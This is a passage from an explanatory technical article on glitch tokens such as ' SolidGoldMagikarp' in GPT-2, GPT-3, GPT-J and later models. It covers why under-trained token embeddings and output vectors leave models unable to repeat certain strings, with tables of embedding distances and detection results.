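The wording of the prompt was therefore enough to produce the being and its ambitions, and the tokens added only some odd vocabulary. This control does not cover the twelve requests to repeat a string, which don't involve beings or goals. In those requests the tokens did trigger the insults and evasions, since the model repeated most ordinary tokens without trouble. But the control does show how easily a model fills a gap with a familiar kind of text, and there is no more reason to look for a hidden message in "You are a banana" than in the talk of a sentient being.

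### What became of the tokens

By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT could repeat the strings, and Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that OpenAI had patched it. The older GPT-3 models still responded abnormally. OpenAI withdrew those models in January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the experiments with davinci-instruct-beta. GPT-2 and GPT-J are still freely available.

Newer models mostly avoid the problem because they use a different tokenizer. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a post from April 2023, explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k_base, a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. This vocabulary splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which are all common enough for the model to handle.

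At least two of the old strings were also single tokens in the new vocabulary. One was " guiActive", now number 71927, which ChatGPT still could not repeat in May 2023. The other was " davidjl". In June, Goodside (2023) showed that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". When a user supplied the name in pieces, GPT-4 could join them and write the name correctly, so the problem was in reading the token. Willison gives the token's number as 23282, which is its index in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary. Its index in cl100k_base is between 98,000 and 99,999.

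GPT-4o and GPT-5 use a still larger vocabulary, o200k_base, whose tokenizer also splits a word wherever a capital letter follows a small one. It does this before any merging begins, so that "ChatGPT" becomes "Chat" and "GPT", as *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer* describes. The same rule gives these pieces for the three strings in the title:

| String | Pieces before merging |
|---|---|
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | " Random", "Redditor", "With", "No" |
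| " guiActiveUn" | " gui", "Active", "Un" |
| "PsyNetMessage" | "Psy", "Net", "Message" |

The tokenizer can split a piece further if the vocabulary has no single entry for it, but it can never join two pieces. So none of the three strings can be a single token in o200k_base, or in any later vocabulary that keeps this rule. The rule doesn't prevent an all-lowercase name, such as " davidjl", from being a single token.

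## Why scarce training would make a token unrepeatable

To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it in the prompt and then give it the highest logit. The usual explanation of glitch tokens is that training prepared the model for neither step. It rests on three premises:

1. Training adjusts an embedding only when the model reads that token. A token that the model never reads keeps an embedding that carries no information.
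2. Training adjusts every output vector at every step, and it only ever pushes down a token that never comes next.
3. The model therefore cannot recognise the token and cannot easily produce it.

### Reading the token

A token's embedding affects a prediction only if the token is in the text. On every other training step, changing the embedding would not change the model's error, so training leaves it alone. The exception is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step. Land and Bartolo explain that weight decay pulls the embeddings of tokens that never appear in training towards zero, and that without it they keep their small starting values. Either way, training adds no information to these embeddings about the tokens' subjects, such as Reddit or rockets.

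Many glitch tokens did occur in the training text, which is an objection to this explanation. Neel Nanda, commenting on the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins, reported that 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary never occur in OpenWebText, but the catalogue also includes tokens that do occur there, such as " petertodd". Such tokens could have been rare in training but not absent, and nobody has established how many examples a model needs to learn to repeat a token.

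The layers could in principle tell a token with an untrained embedding apart from others, because its random numbers still differ from every other token's. But to repeat the token, the model must also link its embedding to its output vector. In a model that keeps the two separate, training has had no examples from which to learn that link.

### Writing the token

The claim about output vectors follows from the way models learn. At each position in the training text, the model gives every token i a probability p_i. The error is −log p for the token that actually comes next. Let y_i be 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The derivative of the error with respect to the logit z_i is p_i − y_i, and since z_i = h · u_i, the gradient for the output vector is (p_i − y_i)h. Training subtracts a small multiple η of it:

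```
u_i  ←  u_i − η (p_i − y_i) h
```

For the token that comes next, p_i − 1 is negative, so its output vector moves towards h. Every other output vector moves away from h by ηp_i h, which lowers that token's logit whenever the model is in a similar state. A token that never comes next in training gets only this second kind of update.

But the pushes shrink as the token's probability falls, because they are proportional to p_i. When that probability is one in a million, each push is a millionth of ηh, whereas a single appearance as the next token would move the vector back by almost all of ηh. Optimisers used in practice rescale these steps, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests how a few accidental examples could be enough for a token such as " volunte".

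Land and Bartolo expect the output vectors of unseen tokens to end up pointing in a similar direction, because these tokens all start with similar probabilities and training pushes them away from the same final states. GPT-2's last normalization step can also keep a token's logit low regardless of the prompt. It adds a constant to the final state, which raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, called a bias. McCormick (2025), drawing on a notebook by Nanda, reports that the most positive biases belong to frequent words such as "the" and "and", and the most negative to word fragments and very rare tokens like "RandomRedditor".

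### From a blank input to a wrong answer

We can conclude that the model will fail without knowing how it will fail. Nanda suggested that an unread token acts somewhat like a gap in the prompt, and that gaps disrupt a model because its training text has none. Another possibility in the same comment is that the model confuses the token with one that happens to have a similar embedding. That would fit with ChatGPT consistently producing "reception" for " guiActiveUn", but nobody could have predicted that word from either idea.

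Scarce training does not always lead to failure, either. GPT2-xl copied about half of the glitch tokens when it had examples to follow, so the explanation has to account for differences between models.

One such difference is whether the embeddings are tied. In GPT-2 they are, meaning a token's input embedding is also its output vector, so training keeps changing an unseen token's embedding as it pushes down that token's logit. When the token appears in a prompt, the layers receive a vector that training has shaped almost entirely to keep that logit low. Nanda thought this explained much of GPT-2's odd behaviour, and warned that findings about GPT-2's embeddings might not carry over to GPT-3.

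Nanda only believed that GPT-3 was untied, though, based on personal correspondence with someone who had worked on the model. The best-known answers, such as "You are a banana", came from GPT-3, so explaining them by separate weights for reading and writing tokens relies on that private remark. GPT-J is a better test case because it is known to be untied.

A reader of the follow-up post guessed that untied embeddings make GPT-J worse at repeating rare tokens. This is plausible, since in a tied model a layer that passes the embedding along unchanged already favours the right token. The difference would explain why GPT-J did worse than GPT2-xl, but GPT2-small also has tied embeddings and did no better than GPT-J.

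### Distance from the centroid

If GPT-J's training left some embeddings almost untouched, they should lie close together, away from the ones it adjusted. Their distances from the centroid fit this prediction. The average token in GPT-J is at 1.003, while "PsyNetMessage" is at 0.063, " RandomRedditorWithNo" at 0.064 and " guiActiveUn" at 0.078. The 28 tokens closest to the centroid all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642, as one would expect if training had affected them alike.

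The list that Rumbelow and Watkins published also allows a finer test. A fragment left over from building a longer token should have had less training than the longer token, and so should lie closer to the centroid:

| Fragment | Distance | Longer token | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| " guiActiveUn" | 0.078 | " guiActiveUnfocused" | 0.094 |
| " externalToEVA" | 0.064 | " externalToEVAOnly" | 0.089 |
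| "StreamerBot" | 0.063 | "TPPStreamerBot" | 0.108 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 0.064 | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 0.143 |
| " TheNitrome" | 0.064 | " TheNitromeFan" | 0.064 |
| " RandomRedditor" | 0.064 | " RandomRedditorWithNo" | 0.064 |
| "reportprint" | 0.145 | "embedreportprint" | 0.063 |

The first four pairs fit the explanation. In the next two, both tokens are at the bottom of the range, which suggests that GPT-J was trained on very few examples of either. Only "reportprint" clearly goes against the explanation.

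The pattern is less consistent in GPT-2. In GPT2-xl it reverses. The average distance is 1.84, but " RandomRedditor" is at 3.33, among the farthest tokens, and the closest are common words such as " It" and " That". In GPT2-small, " externalToEVA" is the closest token at 1.53, compared with an average of 3.39. But "soDeliveryDate" (5.41) and "inventoryQuantity" (5.23), also in the catalogue, are among the farthest, and " gmaxwell" is near the average.

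Stuart Armstrong had suggested to Rumbelow and Watkins that the tokens near the centroid had moved least from their starting values. They rejected this because glitch tokens occur at all distances from the centroid, and because some very common tokens, such as "advertisement", are as close to it as glitch tokens. But for GPT-2 their objection assumes that an unseen token keeps its starting vector, which isn't true in a tied model. Nanda described two ways for such a model to keep a token's logit low. It can give the token a vector close to the centroid and a large negative bias, or a vector far from the centroid that points away from the usual final states. Nanda's plot of token frequencies shows both kinds among the rarest tokens. GPT2-small may have mostly ended up with the first kind and GPT2-xl with the second, but nobody has tracked the vectors through training to find out.

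Another objection is that the closeness is a quirk of geometry. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the glitch tokens seemed "closer to everything than anything else is". A reader identified this as hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubness also occurs outside language models, as when music retrieval researchers were puzzled that their system kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song.

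For any point x, the average squared distance to all the tokens equals the squared distance from x to the centroid plus the tokens' average squared distance from the centroid. In GPT-J that second term is about 1, so a token almost at the centroid is about 1.0 away from a typical token, while two ordinary tokens are about 1.4 apart.

Hubness explains why the odd strings kept turning up in the search through clusters, but not why " attRot" is near the centroid and " duck" is not. It also cannot be the cause of the failures, because in GPT2-xl the glitch tokens are far from the centroid and the model still failed on half of them.

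### Tokens that can never win

Position can matter in a stricter way. The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Suppose the output vector u_0 of some token lies inside the hull of the others, so that u_0 = a_1u_1 + … + a_nu_n. For any final state h,

```
h · u_0  =  a_1(h · u_1) + … + a_n(h · u_n)  ≤  the largest h · u_i
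```

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It can equal the largest only if all the tokens with a positive weight tie, and for a point strictly inside the hull this happens only when h is zero. So no prompt can make the model choose this token at temperature 0. The same proof works for tokens with biases once each bias is appended to its token's vector as an extra coordinate.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) credits the result to work from 2020 and gives an exact method for finding such tokens, which were rare in the models it examined. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how an outsider could find them from a model's answers alone. Outsiders could have tested GPT-3 this way, but the paper appeared two months after OpenAI withdrew the old models.

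In 2023, a reader who suspected that the glitch tokens lay inside the hull ran a rougher test on GPT-J. The reader drew 3 million random directions and recorded which token had the highest product with each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never had the highest product, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones. As a control, the reader replaced the embeddings with random vectors, and every vector had the highest product at least 16 times. The glitch tokens therefore have an unusual position.

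But the test calculated logits by multiplying the final state by GPT-J's input embeddings. That is correct for a tied model, whereas GPT-J uses separate output vectors. Of the first 93 tokens, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never won either, although GPT-J writes such characters all the time. The most frequent winners included "gif" and "kids", whose embeddings are also among the farthest from the centroid. So the test mostly measured the distances again, and it cannot identify which tokens GPT-J is unable to output.

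GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embeddings and its output. The researcher who distinguished unspeakable from hard-to-speak tokens tested this model more directly, by setting the final state equal to a token's own output vector and checking which token scored highest. Another token scores higher if its vector points in a similar direction and is long enough to give a larger dot product.

In GPT2-small, 14 printable tokens lost, mostly to " pione", a fragment of "pioneer". They included " externalToEVA" and " TheNitrome". In GPT2-xl, 33 lost, including " externalToEVA" and " RandomRedditor". Of these, 29 lost to "rawdownload", which is also the farthest from the centroid. This is good evidence for the account of output vectors above. If training pushes all unseen tokens in the same direction, their vectors should bunch together, and the longest should beat the rest.

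" RandomRedditorWithNo", " guiActiveUn" and "PsyNetMessage" are not on either list, so any difficulty GPT-2 has with them is not caused by their output vectors pointing to a different token. The researcher also predicted that GPT2-small would answer " pione" when asked for one of the tokens whose output vectors point to " pione". It did not, so these vectors alone don't determine the wrong answer.

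A further test was meant to show whether any final state at all could make a losing token win. It used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions. Here the conditions were that the token's logit must exceed every other logit by a small margin. The results changed twice:

| Version | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|
| first, without biases | 11 of 14 unspeakable, including " externalToEVA" | 4 of 33 unspeakable; " externalToEVA" and " RandomRedditor" reachable |
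| corrected to include biases | not reported | all 33 unspeakable |
| later warning of a bug | probably fewer unspeakable | probably fewer unspeakable |

The warning now at the top of the post does not describe the bug, but the code as first posted contains an error that would have this effect. It compares the token's logit with those of the whole vocabulary, including the token itself, and no number can exceed itself by a margin. The program should therefore find no solution for any token. It found "solutions" only when the margin was so small that the software treated it as zero. The software can then return a tie, and a rounding error may make a reachable token look unspeakable. Until someone repeats the calculation, the lists of losing tokens are more trustworthy than the "unspeakable" labels.

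### Models with known training text

All of these tests measure the supposed effects of scarce training rather than the scarcity itself. For OLMo, an open model, Land and Bartolo could compare those effects with how often each token occurred in the training text, because the model's developers supplied the counts.

They used two indicators. For untied models, they measured the length of the input embedding, which should be small if the token was rarely read. For tied models, they took tokens that were certainly unused, averaged their output vectors to get u_ref, and calculated how far each token's direction differs from it:

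```
indicator_i  =  1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (|u_i| |u_ref|)
```

A value near 0 means the token points in the same direction as the unused ones. In OLMo, the indicators followed the counts closely over ten orders of magnitude.

They then tested each model with repetitive prompts that make it assign a high probability to a normal token, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. Usually they tested only the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious indicators. For OLMo they tested nearly the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the 2% sample. The indicators therefore identify most of the tokens that fail in this way, though their link to behaviour is noisy and the 1% limit is strict.

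Models that share a vocabulary but not their training text offer the most telling comparison:

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

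GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same text they used to train the model, and it has hardly any under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has nearly eighteen times as many. Similarly, GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary with different training text and has three to four times as many under-trained tokens as the GPT-2 models. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J and Phi-2, but not for GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, but Pythia and OLMo both have untied embeddings and are almost the same size, so the training text is the most likely cause.

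### Newer vocabularies

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, including 2,450 in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B and 556 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Both models' vocabularies add many new entries to the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o also had problem tokens, including some of the Chinese spam in its vocabulary. In StarCoder2, whose developers published the text used to build its vocabulary, several long tokens came from a single document that repeated a string of dummy Latin.

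The number of glitch tokens depends on more than the vocabulary and the training text. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but the smaller model had 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and the larger one had 800. The larger model may have been trained on more text, or it may have learned more from rare examples.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three later methods that look for other symptoms. GlitchHunter looks for tight clusters of embeddings, GlitchProber for unusual activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchMiner for tokens that make the model's output uncertain. One would expect embeddings that training has hardly changed to form clusters. Uncertainty is a less reliable sign, because some models assign almost all the probability to a wrong answer.

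*GlitchPatch* (2026) aims to repair glitch tokens by splitting the affected string into different tokens, without changing the model's weights. This makes sense if the fault is in the token's own vectors, as ChatGPT's trouble with the single token "rawdownload" suggested.

Strange entries in a vocabulary can also come from too many training examples. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this explanation for groups of ethically troubling tokens it found along some of the strongest shared directions in the output vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It attributes glitch tokens to too few examples.
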